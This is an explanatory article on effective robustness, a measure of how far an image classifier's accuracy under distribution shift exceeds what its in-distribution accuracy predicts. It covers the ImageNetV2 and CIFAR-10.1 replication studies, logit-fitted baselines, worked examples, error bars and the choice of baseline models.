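# Effective robustness: measuring accuracy under distribution shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts

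## Why accuracy on shifted data is not enough to measure robustness

Effective robustness is a statistic for comparing machine learning models on data that differ from their training data. Taori, Dave and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) for image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Later work applied it to other models, including language models. Before the 2020 paper, researchers usually cited a higher score on some set of unusual images as evidence that a technique made a classifier more robust. Taori and colleagues objected that such a score doesn't separate how accurate the classifier is in general from how well it keeps its accuracy when the images change.

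### Terms and test sets

A classifier learns from a training set of correctly labeled examples. Developers then measure its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, on a test set kept out of training. Normally both sets come from the same source and are collected the same way, and accuracy on such a test set is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set for the same task that was collected differently or altered. The difference between the two kinds of data is called the distribution shift.

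A shift is natural if the examples are unmodified, such as photographs from a new source. It is synthetic if someone deliberately altered existing examples, for instance by adding noise, simulating fog or computing tiny pixel changes that mislead a classifier.

Models also differ in how they are trained. Some train only on the task's own training set. Others are pre-trained on a large general collection of data. Developers may then train them further on the task's own data, which is called fine-tuning, or use them on the task without that training, which is called zero-shot use. "In-distribution" (ID) is defined relative to the task, so a zero-shot model's accuracy on an ordinary test set still counts as its ID accuracy, even though the model never trained on the matching training set.

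Two image datasets supply most of the ID test sets in this field. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects, and what researchers call its test set is usually its validation set of 50,000 images. CIFAR-10 is far smaller, with 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck; 10,000 of them are for testing. Several shifted test sets recur alongside these two:

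- ImageNetV2 consists of 10,000 new photographs, which Benjamin Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.
- CIFAR-10.1 is the same team's reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set, with about 2,000 new images. A second reproduction, CIFAR-10.2, followed later.
- For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had people photograph objects in their own homes against random backgrounds and from random angles, which gave 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet.
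- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A is hard by construction: Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes because a standard network, ResNet-50, got them wrong, although people still label about 90% of them correctly.

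### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for most of a decade, and the high scores might have reflected familiarity with those particular images. The idea behind effective robustness grew out of an attempt to check this by making new test sets in the same way as the old ones and seeing whether the scores held.

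In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues began with CIFAR-10, the smaller dataset. Its creators had picked the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web pictures sorted under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and chose new pictures in the same proportions. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", for example, so a new set full of airliners would have tested something different. One author selected candidates using the original instruction sheet, a second reviewed them, and the team removed near-duplicates of existing images. Nobody ran a classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

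For ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, went back to the photo site Flickr and collected images uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it, which roughly measures how plainly the image shows its class. The team then sampled ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original ImageNet images.

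Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of the scores Recht and colleagues reported, in percent.

| Test set | Model | Original | New | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
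| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Yet the order of the models hardly changed. Plotted with original accuracy on the horizontal axis and new accuracy on the vertical one, they lie close to a straight line, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. A model that is one point better on the old CIFAR-10 images is thus, on average, about 1.7 points better on the new ones. (Later studies found such lines for many other shifts, though not for all.)

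The line also removes most of the original worry that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images. If that had happened, the newest models should have gained little on the new images and the line should have flattened at the top, but it did not. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have caused the same fixed drop in accuracy for all models, which their data cannot exclude. Chance is also a poor explanation for the drop, since the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point either way.

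The remaining difference between the old and new images could be small and still affect accuracy, as the team showed with another test set. They built it from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr photographs, using the ten images per class that workers had selected most often. Average accuracy on this set was 2 points higher than on the original, whereas on the matched set it was almost 12 points lower.

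### People on the same images

The ImageNetV2 images may be harder than the original ones, or more of them may be mislabelled, and either would lower a classifier's accuracy. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this by measuring how well people did on both datasets. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the 1,000 classes, with extra practice on dog breeds and other animals, and then labelled 1,000 images from each dataset in shuffled order. They could consult a labelling guide and 100 training images per class. To keep wrong labels from affecting the comparison, the team scored people and models by multi-label accuracy, which counts any class that is actually in the image as correct. For example, a photograph may show a desk, a monitor and a coffee mug, while the official label names only one of them.

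All five people scored within one point of the same accuracy on both sets, and the best scored 97.3% on ImageNet and 96.5% on ImageNetV2. The models' accuracy, however, fell by roughly 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50 dropped from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the best model, whose training data included a billion Instagram images, dropped from 95.5% to 89.6%.

Five authors are a small and unusual sample, and with 1,000 images per set, the study could have missed a drop of a point or two in human accuracy. Three of the five had also reviewed these images earlier, though they then avoided them for six months. But the two who had never seen the images did no worse on the new set than the others. Recht and colleagues found a similar result in a smaller check on CIFAR-10.

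Whether machines beat people at ImageNet is a separate question. The older human error rate of 5.1%, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), applies only to the original benchmark. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that by 2022 two models had surpassed the best of Shankar and colleagues' labelers on the original ImageNet images, though not on the object classes. Neither comparison tests whether accuracy holds up on new images.

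Two other studies reduced the estimated drop but did not eliminate it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching of selection frequencies. Each frequency was a noisy estimate because only about ten workers judged each image. The raw Flickr candidates were probably worse examples of their classes on average, so a high measured frequency was often an overestimate. ImageNet's images had already been through one selection, so their high frequencies were more often accurate. With 40 new judgements per image, the average frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the original measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. Correcting for this bias reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5.

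*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 to images with several valid labels. It estimates that these make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 and 16% of ImageNet. When any valid label counted as correct, the drops across 315 models shrank from roughly 6–14 points to 0–11, and 78 models had accuracies on the two datasets within a point of each other. But separate projects relabelled the two datasets, so some of the difference in multi-label rates may reflect how readily each group of annotators accepted extra labels. The paper also quotes estimates by Shankar and colleagues, based on samples of each dataset, which are much closer together at 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for ImageNet.

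It seems likely that ImageNetV2's pictures are a little less clear-cut than ImageNet's and that this explains a good part of the drop in accuracy. This difference hardly affects trained people, however, and wrong labels cannot explain the rest of the drop, because the models in Shankar and colleagues' experiment lost accuracy even under corrected labels. For effective robustness, the exact size of the drop matters less than the line relating models' accuracy on the two datasets. The models still lie on a line in Engstrom and colleagues' corrected data, with a slope of about 1.01, down from 1.13 before correction. Any loss that all models share cancels out when you compare a model with others on the same images.

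### Two models and two rankings

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B ranks first by OOD accuracy, with a one-point lead, but A ranks first by the size of the drop, since it loses 5 points and B loses 14.

For someone who needs a classifier for the shifted images and has only these two, B is the better choice because it classifies one more image in a hundred correctly. OOD accuracy is the right measure for that choice, but a poor measure of whether B copes better with the shift. B's lead over A shrinks from ten percentage points on the original distribution to one on the shifted images, which is why Taori and colleagues would call A the more robust model.

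ID accuracy is a confounder here, meaning another quantity that affects OOD accuracy and so distorts comparisons of robustness. Changes that make a classifier better in general, such as a better network design, tend to raise both its ID and OOD accuracy, as seen in the lines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If OOD accuracy rises with a new training technique, the technique may have made the classifier more resistant to the shift, or it may just have made the classifier better in general. Researchers cannot tell which happened from OOD accuracy alone.

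Measuring the drop in accuracy instead does not solve the problem, because the drop also depends on ID accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 line, a model with 93% accuracy on the original test set loses about 8.5 points, and a model with 98% loses about 5. The second model needs no special resistance to the shift to get the smaller drop, because the line predicts that drop for any model with 98% ID accuracy. A small drop can even be a bad sign. A program that guesses at random among ten equally common classes has essentially no drop, because it scores about 10% on any test set.

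Neither ranking accounts for what shifted accuracy is normal at a given ID accuracy. Suppose ordinary models with 80% on the standard set usually get 68% on the shifted one, and those with 90% usually get 80%. Then A is seven points above the usual score and B is four points below it. If the usual scores are instead 75% and 76%, A and B are both unremarkable, and the difference between a drop of 5 points and a drop of 14 is no evidence that either model is robust. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what one would expect of an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy.

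## Computing effective robustness step by step

To compute effective robustness, you need an ID test set, an OOD test set for the same task, and a group of baseline models that use no robustness technique. The baseline models show what OOD accuracy is normal at each level of ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Match the label sets, keeping only the classes that appear in both test sets. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so the ID accuracy for that pair comes from the ImageNet test images in those 113 classes. With all 1,000 classes on one side, a difference between easy and hard classes could pass for an effect of the shift.
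2. Score every baseline model on both test sets. Each model yields a pair of accuracies, acc_ID and acc_OOD, as fractions between 0 and 1.
3. Apply the logit function to all of these accuracies: logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).
4. Fit a straight line by ordinary least squares, with the logit of ID accuracy as the predictor and the logit of OOD accuracy as the outcome. The fit gives a slope w and an intercept b.
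5. Transform the line back into accuracies with the inverse of the logit, expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The result is the baseline function, β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b).
6. For the model f that you want to judge, subtract the predicted OOD accuracy from the measured one: ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for β in this form. The model is above the baseline curve if ρ is positive and below it if ρ is negative. Choosing which models belong in the baseline is a separate decision that can change the result.

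Taori and colleagues' conclusions held when they redrew their plots with accuracy on all of ImageNet, so label matching mattered little to them. Poorly matched categories may still weaken the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. On YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames in 24 broad categories, ID accuracy explained only 83% of the variance in OOD accuracy, compared with at least 95% on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a second video set. Taori and colleagues suspect this is because the 24 categories correspond badly to ImageNet's classes.

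With several OOD test sets there is one more choice to make. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, averaged each model's accuracy over five shifted versions of ImageNet and fitted one curve to the averages. Fitting a curve for each test set and averaging the residuals is just as reasonable, but will generally give a somewhat different number. (Anyone who writes code from that paper should also know that it prints the logit as ln(1/(1 − x)), which is a misprint.)

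### Logit and probit scaling

Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line through raw accuracies can hold only over a limited range. The CIFAR-10 line from the previous section has a slope of 1.69 and predicts about 84.5% accuracy on the new images for a model with 93% on the old ones. The same line predicts zero accuracy on the new images at an ID accuracy of about 43%, and negative accuracy below that, although random guessing among ten classes still gets 10% right.

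The logit removes the limits by stretching the scale near 0 and 1. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, adds 0.70. The logit has no finite value at exactly 0 or 1, so a model that gets every image wrong cannot be plotted.

Some papers instead use the probit, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) fits its lines this way and describes the two transformations as closely related. In the middle of the range, a logit is roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times the corresponding probit, so the choice has little effect on predictions. It does change the intercept and the size of the residuals, so w and b from a probit fit can't be used in the logit formula.

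*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) compared the scales on the same models. The R² values below are the share of the variance in the outcome that the line explains on each scale.

| Scale | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

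Their logit fits have w = 0.8318 and b = −0.4736 for CIFAR-10, and w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 fit closely matches the result for the Wide ResNet in the previous section's table, which scored 95.9% on the original images and 89.7% on the new ones, where the formula predicts 89.6%. The slope of 0.83 differs from the earlier 1.69 because it is in logits rather than percentage points. In percentage points, the logit curve rises by about 1.5 points per point of ID accuracy at 90%, and by about 1.9 at 95%.

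### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the baseline fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.6, which are fairly close to the real ImageNetV2 values.

Model C scores 76% on the ID test set and 66% on the OOD test set. The logit of 0.76 is 1.15, subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.55, and expit(0.55) gives a predicted OOD accuracy of 63.5%. So ρ = 66 − 63.5 = +2.5 points. The same prediction can be computed from odds. A model with 76% accuracy gets 3.17 images right for each one it gets wrong. With a slope of 1, the shift multiplies those odds by e^(−0.6), or 0.55, which gives 1.74 to 1, or 63.5%.

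Model D scores 85% on ID data and 76% on shifted data. The logit of 0.85 is 1.73, and subtracting 0.60 gives 1.13, which converts to a predicted shifted accuracy of 75.7%. Its effective robustness ρ is therefore +0.3 points. Model D's shifted accuracy is ten points higher than Model C's, but the baseline predicts almost all of that lead from Model D's higher ID accuracy.

A percentage point of ρ corresponds to different distances on the logit scale at different accuracies. Model C lies 0.11 above the line on that scale. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points this distance would correspond to at other ID accuracies. The other columns describe a model exactly on the baseline curve.

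| ID accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | OOD/ID ratio | ρ for a logit residual of 0.11 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.4 | 14.6 | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| 76 | 63.5 | 12.5 | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| 85 | 75.7 | 9.3 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| 95 | 91.2 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 99 | 98.2 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.2 |

At 95% ID accuracy, Model C's advantage would shrink to 0.8 points. The baseline there predicts 91.2% accuracy on the shifted images, so even a perfect score would give a ρ of only 8.8. A table that lists +2.5 for a weak model and +0.8 for a strong one therefore doesn't show that the weak model is more robust. The simplest remedy is to compare models with similar ID accuracy. Where that is impossible, reporting the logit residual beside ρ at least lets readers see whether the ranking depends on the scale.

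### Relative robustness

A robustness intervention is a change to training, data or architecture that is meant to help under distribution shift. To judge one, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness. If f′ is the model with the intervention and f the same model without it, then

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f).

They require both ρ and τ to be positive before they call an intervention useful, because an intervention can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Suppose a technique turns Model D into Model C. Effective robustness rises from +0.3 to +2.5, but τ = 66 − 76 = −10, so Model D is still the better choice for classifying the shifted images.

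This happened in one of Singh and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, where averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a network gave ρ = +0.5 and τ = −10.6.

A positive τ is also not enough to show that a model is especially resistant to the shift. If a better training schedule moves a model along the invented curve from 76% to 85% ID accuracy, its OOD accuracy rises from 63.5% to 75.7%, and τ is +12.2. This gain helps users and is probably a good reason to adopt the schedule, but we would expect the same gain from any ordinary improvement of that size in ID accuracy.

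### What the subtraction controls for

The model with the better training schedule has ρ = 0 before and after. Effective robustness controls for ID accuracy in the sense that ρ stays at 0 however far a model moves along the baseline curve. Neither OOD accuracy nor the drop has this property.

ρ is a regression residual, the part of a model's score that the fitted curve doesn't explain. It compares the model with other models that have the same ID accuracy. Measuring a technique's causal effect would instead require comparing the model with one trained in the same way but without the technique. The residual can reflect anything that sets the model apart from the baseline group, including the technique, the architecture, additional training data or a lucky training run. Taori and colleagues note that on other shifts, expected accuracy may depend on more than ID accuracy, for example on architecture.

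An intervention can also change ID accuracy, which can change ρ even when OOD accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model on the invented curve has 85% ID accuracy and 75.7% OOD accuracy, and a technique lowers its ID accuracy to 80% without affecting its OOD accuracy. The curve predicts 68.7% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, so ρ rises from 0 to +7.0. Relative robustness, τ, is zero because the model does no better on shifted images than before. If the two versions differ only in the technique and each is trained several times, the average τ is a fair estimate of the technique's causal effect on OOD accuracy. It does not show whether that effect came through general accuracy or through something specific to the shift.

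### Error bars

Each accuracy is estimated from a limited number of images, so Miller and colleagues put a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval around it, and Taori and colleagues use a 99.5% interval. The method treats each image as an independent trial that the model gets right with some unknown probability. The 95% interval excludes any value of that probability that would give the model a 2.5% chance or less of scoring at least as high as it did, or of scoring at least as low.

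The 95% confidence interval for Model C's 66% OOD accuracy is about ±0.9 points with 10,000 test images, as in ImageNetV2, about ±2.1 points with 2,000, as in CIFAR-10.1, and almost ±3 points with 1,109, as in the video set ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Error in the ID accuracy also shifts the prediction, which adds roughly half a point of uncertainty to the 63.5% if the ID test set has 50,000 images. So with 10,000 OOD images, sampling error could hardly produce Model C's +2.5, but it could easily produce Model D's +0.3.

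The fitted line is also uncertain. Taori and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They resample the baseline models with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, and refit the line. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the lines form a band around the original fit. The band is probably somewhat too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the models as independent when many are closely related, such as several sizes of one network.

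This band shows how well the data determine the average trend. It does not show how far a typical single model lies from the trend, and with many baseline models it can be very thin while individual models scatter widely on either side. To decide whether one model is unusual, you have to compare its residual with that scatter. Singh and colleagues do this with the standard deviation of the baseline residuals in logits,

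d = √(ΣR² / (n − 2)),

where R is a baseline model's residual and n the number of baseline models. An intervention counts as a significant improvement in their study if the model lies more than one d above the line and τ is positive. If d were 0.05 in the invented example, the thresholds would be 64.6% for Model C, which passes, and 76.6% for Model D, which fails. One standard deviation is a lenient standard, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, about one ordinary model in six exceeds it.

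A paired bootstrap compares two models more precisely when both are tested on the same images. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, drew 10,000 random resamples of the test images and applied each one to all models, so that an unusually hard resample affected every model. Ponnock points out that the resulting intervals still ignore differences between training runs. These differences can be large. When Singh and colleagues repeated some of their runs, OOD accuracy sometimes varied a good deal even though ID accuracy barely changed.

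Small values of ρ also depend on which paper's baseline fit one uses. AlexNet, an early network that scored 56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2 in the previous section's table, lies 0.2 points above Andreassen and colleagues' curve. Taori and colleagues, who used their own measurements and baseline models, put it 0.28 points below theirs. A ρ of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence for an argument.

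### Models outside the baseline range

The formula gives a prediction for any ID accuracy, even one far from any baseline model's. Suppose the baseline models in the invented example cluster around 70%, and the true slope is 0.9 instead of 1. The two lines match at 70%, but at 95% the line with slope 0.9 predicts 89.4% instead of 91.2%. This 1.8-point error is more than twice what Model C's advantage would be at 95%. Andreassen and colleagues therefore ask for baseline models that range from low to high accuracy, and they added several simple, weak classifiers to their own set.

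The trend may also bend, so one line may not fit it. On ImageNet-A, a set of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A line fitted only to the weaker models would predict near-chance scores for the stronger ones, so they would all appear to have very high effective robustness. Taori and colleagues instead fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

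The opposite problem arises when the models have nearly the same ID score. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 pre-trained networks on images of white blood cells from different laboratories and scanners. Instead of accuracy, they used macro-F1, which gives each cell type equal weight. ID scores were between 0.98 and 0.997, while scores on the other laboratories' images were 34 to 72% lower. The ID scores varied too little to determine the slope of the fitted line well, and the residuals ranked the models in mostly the same order as the OOD scores did. They concluded that effective robustness was uninformative for their comparison.

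### Comparison with the drop and the ratio

The drop, acc_ID − acc_OOD, and the ratio, acc_OOD / acc_ID, are simpler measures that need no baseline models. The ratio is easy to interpret as the share of a model's accuracy that remains under the shift. But like the drop, it depends on ID accuracy. Every model on the invented curve has ρ = 0, yet the ratio rises from 0.71 for the weakest model in the table to 0.99 for the strongest.

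As a result, both simple measures can reverse the ranking given by effective robustness. Model C loses 10 points and has a ratio of 0.87, while Model D loses 9 and has a ratio of 0.89, so both measures rank Model D higher, but effective robustness ranks Model C higher. When models have equal ID accuracy, all three measures rank them by OOD accuracy.

Ponnock's study shows how much can depend on this choice. Ponnock uses "effective robustness" to mean the ratio, and warns that Taori and colleagues define the term differently. The study examines vision transformers, image classifiers that compute attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image draws on every other part. Ponnock compared two ways of passing on what a pre-trained teacher network had learned. Some students started from the teacher's weights and were fine-tuned. Others started from random weights and learned to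 reproduce the teacher's attention maps while training on the task.

Across 15 attention-copying runs, the ratio had a correlation of +0.978 with the epoch (pass through the training data) at which a run stopped. By this measure, robustness improves with longer training. Ponnock then recalculated the results as residuals from a fitted probit line, using three different sets of baseline models, and the correlation became negative each time, between −0.56 and −0.85. Longer training raised OOD accuracy, but by less than the line predicted from the rise in ID accuracy.

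The fine-tuned student had a higher ratio than the attention-copying student in all three pairs, by 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018. But its residual was lower in the first two pairs and higher in the third, whichever baseline Ponnock used. The attention-copying students in the first two pairs had stopped earliest and had the lowest ID accuracy, 82.5% and 86.1%, compared with about 89% for the fine-tuned students. So a good part of the fine-tuned students' lead in the ratio probably reflects their higher ID accuracy.

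However, the residuals are weak evidence on their own. Ponnock had only 24 models, with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, which is a narrow base for fitting a line. All three baselines also included the fine-tuned students, one of the two groups being compared. Ponnock ran the check after the main analysis and presents it as a sensitivity test, not a replacement for the ratio. The paper's main conclusions rest largely on comparisons at equal or nearly equal ID accuracy. When Ponnock compared saved versions of both kinds of student at about 88% ID accuracy, the ratios differed by at most 0.005, and the differences went in both directions.

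## Choosing the baseline models and checking the fit

A model's effective robustness ρ depends on which models are used to fit the baseline curve β. Choosing different baseline models can change ρ for every model, even though all the accuracies stay the same. The choice of baseline therefore determines what counts as a model with no special robustness.

### Which models count as ordinary

Taori and colleagues include an ImageNet model in the baseline if it was trained only on the standard 1,000-class training set and was not designed for robustness. Of their 204 models, 78 qualify, from AlexNet to the much more accurate EfficientNet family. The main groups they leave out are 86 models with a robustness technique and 30 trained on substantially more data. Under this rule, extra data counts as a possible source of robustness, so a network pre-trained on a billion web images can get a positive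 ρ from its data alone.

Some later studies also put fully fine-tuned models in the baseline, as Ponnock did. A baseline of only fine-tuned models is useful for testing a new fine-tuning method, because ρ then shows whether the method does better than ordinary fine-tuning. But ρ then leaves out any benefit of pre-training that the baseline already includes. If every fine-tuned model lies three points above the line for models trained from scratch (from random starting weights), ρ does not include those three points.

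Even a clear rule for choosing baseline models leaves some judgement calls. Taori and colleagues count AutoAugment, which alters training images with an automatically chosen mix of rotations, color changes and similar edits, as standard training. They count mixup and CutMix, which combine two training images into one, as robustness techniques. Their ImageNetV2 results don't follow this division. EfficientNets B1 to B5 all had a higher ρ with AutoAugment than without it, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, while a ResNet-50 with CutMix had a ρ of −1.1, below the −0.8 of a plain ResNet-50. Reclassifying a few models would hardly change a line fitted to 78 models, but it determines whether readers treat those few models' deviations as findings or noise.

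The ρ values are quite noisy. Four ResNet-50 networks in the baseline, from different training runs, score between 75.7% and 76.1% on ImageNet, yet their ρ values on ImageNetV2 are −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. Across all the standard models, ρ ranges from about −0.9 to +1.0. Networks pre-trained on Instagram photographs have ρ values of +1.3 to +1.6, slightly above that range.

### How closely ordinary models follow a line

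Taori and colleagues' standard models fit a line almost exactly on ImageNetV2 and much more loosely on YTBB-Robust (r² of 0.83). Miller and colleagues looked for such lines in a larger set of more than 3,000 trained models. The set included neural networks and older methods, such as random forests and nearest neighbors, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. The table shows their fits on the probit scale.

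| ID data | OOD data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (nearly the same classes) | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
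| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | Later years, worst-scoring world region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects (position of rendered objects) | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam (animals in camera-trap photos), fine-tuned models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

These R² values differ more than they appear to. The typical distance of a model from the line is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the OOD scores. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, and we ignore the probit scaling, a typical model lies about 0.7 points from the line at an R² of 0.995, 2.2 points at 0.95, 4.1 points at 0.83 and 6.8 points at 0.536. A ρ of +2 points would be remarkable in the first case and ordinary in the other three. R² also rises when the baseline covers a wider range of accuracies, even if the models lie no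 closer to the line, so the residual standard deviation is more useful.

Miller and colleagues also tested which changes to ordinary training leave the line where it is. They took three kinds of CIFAR-10 model: a ridge regression (a simple linear classifier) on the raw pixels, a random-features model and ResNets. They then varied three things:

- the settings that developers choose before training, such as the ResNets' depth (18 to 101 layers) and learning rate;
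- the length of training, by testing each ResNet after every one of 350 passes through the data;
- the amount of training data, from 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images.

Each change moved models up or down the CIFAR-10.2 line, and the R² stayed at 0.99. The team repeated all the tests on CINIC-10, simulated fog and FMoW, with similar results. Taori and colleagues likewise found no effect on ρ for ImageNetV2 when they cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32.

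These results make it easier to build a baseline, because someone with only a few network designs can cover a wide range of ID accuracy by training them on subsets of the data or saving them partway through training. Such models are closely related, though, so 350 saved versions of one network are much weaker evidence about the line than 350 separate networks.

The weak models that Andreassen and colleagues recommend do not always help. When Miller and colleagues added several weak classifiers to Taori and colleagues' ImageNet plots, most lay near the existing line on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but the line predicted them less well on ObjectNet, YTBB-Robust and ImageNet-A. On those three sets, including weak models in the fit could tilt the line in the high-accuracy range, where most new models fall, so fitting it both with and without them is worthwhile.

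### Two baselines for iWildCam

The last two rows of the table show the most serious problem with choosing a baseline. In iWildCam, a classifier names the animal species, if any, in photos from automatic cameras. The training and ID test photos come from the same 243 cameras, and the OOD photos from 48 others with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Miller and colleagues trained ten network designs on this task, both from scratch and by fine-tuning versions pre-trained on ImageNet, and found that the two groups followed different lines.

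When different sets of baseline models give different lines, the sign of ρ can depend on which line is used. Suppose that at an ID score of 40%, one line predicts an OOD score of 24% and the other predicts 30%. A model that scores 40% ID and 27% OOD has a ρ of +3 against the first line and −3 against the second. Both values are correct, but readers can't interpret either without knowing which models were used to fit the line.

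Fine-tuned and from-scratch models don't always separate like this. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, Miller and colleagues found both groups on the same line, so it matters little there which group is the baseline. They suggest, but did not test, that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints may help a network cope with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above, so pretraining on ImageNet helps less. Until someone can predict which tasks behave like iWildCam, it is safest to plot both groups and check whether they fall on the same line.

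The iWildCam trend also depended on weight decay, a common training setting that keeps a network's weights small. Fine-tuned models with some weight decay tended to lie above the line for fine-tuned models with none. If a study fits its baseline to models trained without weight decay and then tests a new method on models trained with it, the method's ρ will include the effect of weight decay. Weight decay did not help in practice, since the models with the best ID and OOD scores did not use it.

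For models trained from scratch, the scores were too imprecise to show whether weight decay mattered. Miller and colleagues used macro-F1, which weights every species equally, and many species had ten or fewer photos in the test set. The resulting measurement error probably explains part of the scatter behind the R² of 0.536.

### Test sets that weaken the fit

Taori and colleagues name two possible reasons for the loose fit on YTBB-Robust, its poorly matched classes and its small size of 2,530 images. The classes seem the more likely cause, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust is less than half as large and still has an r² of 0.95.

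Mismatched classes are easy to fix when only one or two differ. STL-10 has a monkey class where CIFAR-10 has frogs, so Miller and colleagues removed both and prevented the models from predicting "frog". In YTBB-Robust, each category corresponds to a group of ImageNet classes, so deleting a few classes doesn't make the two sets match.

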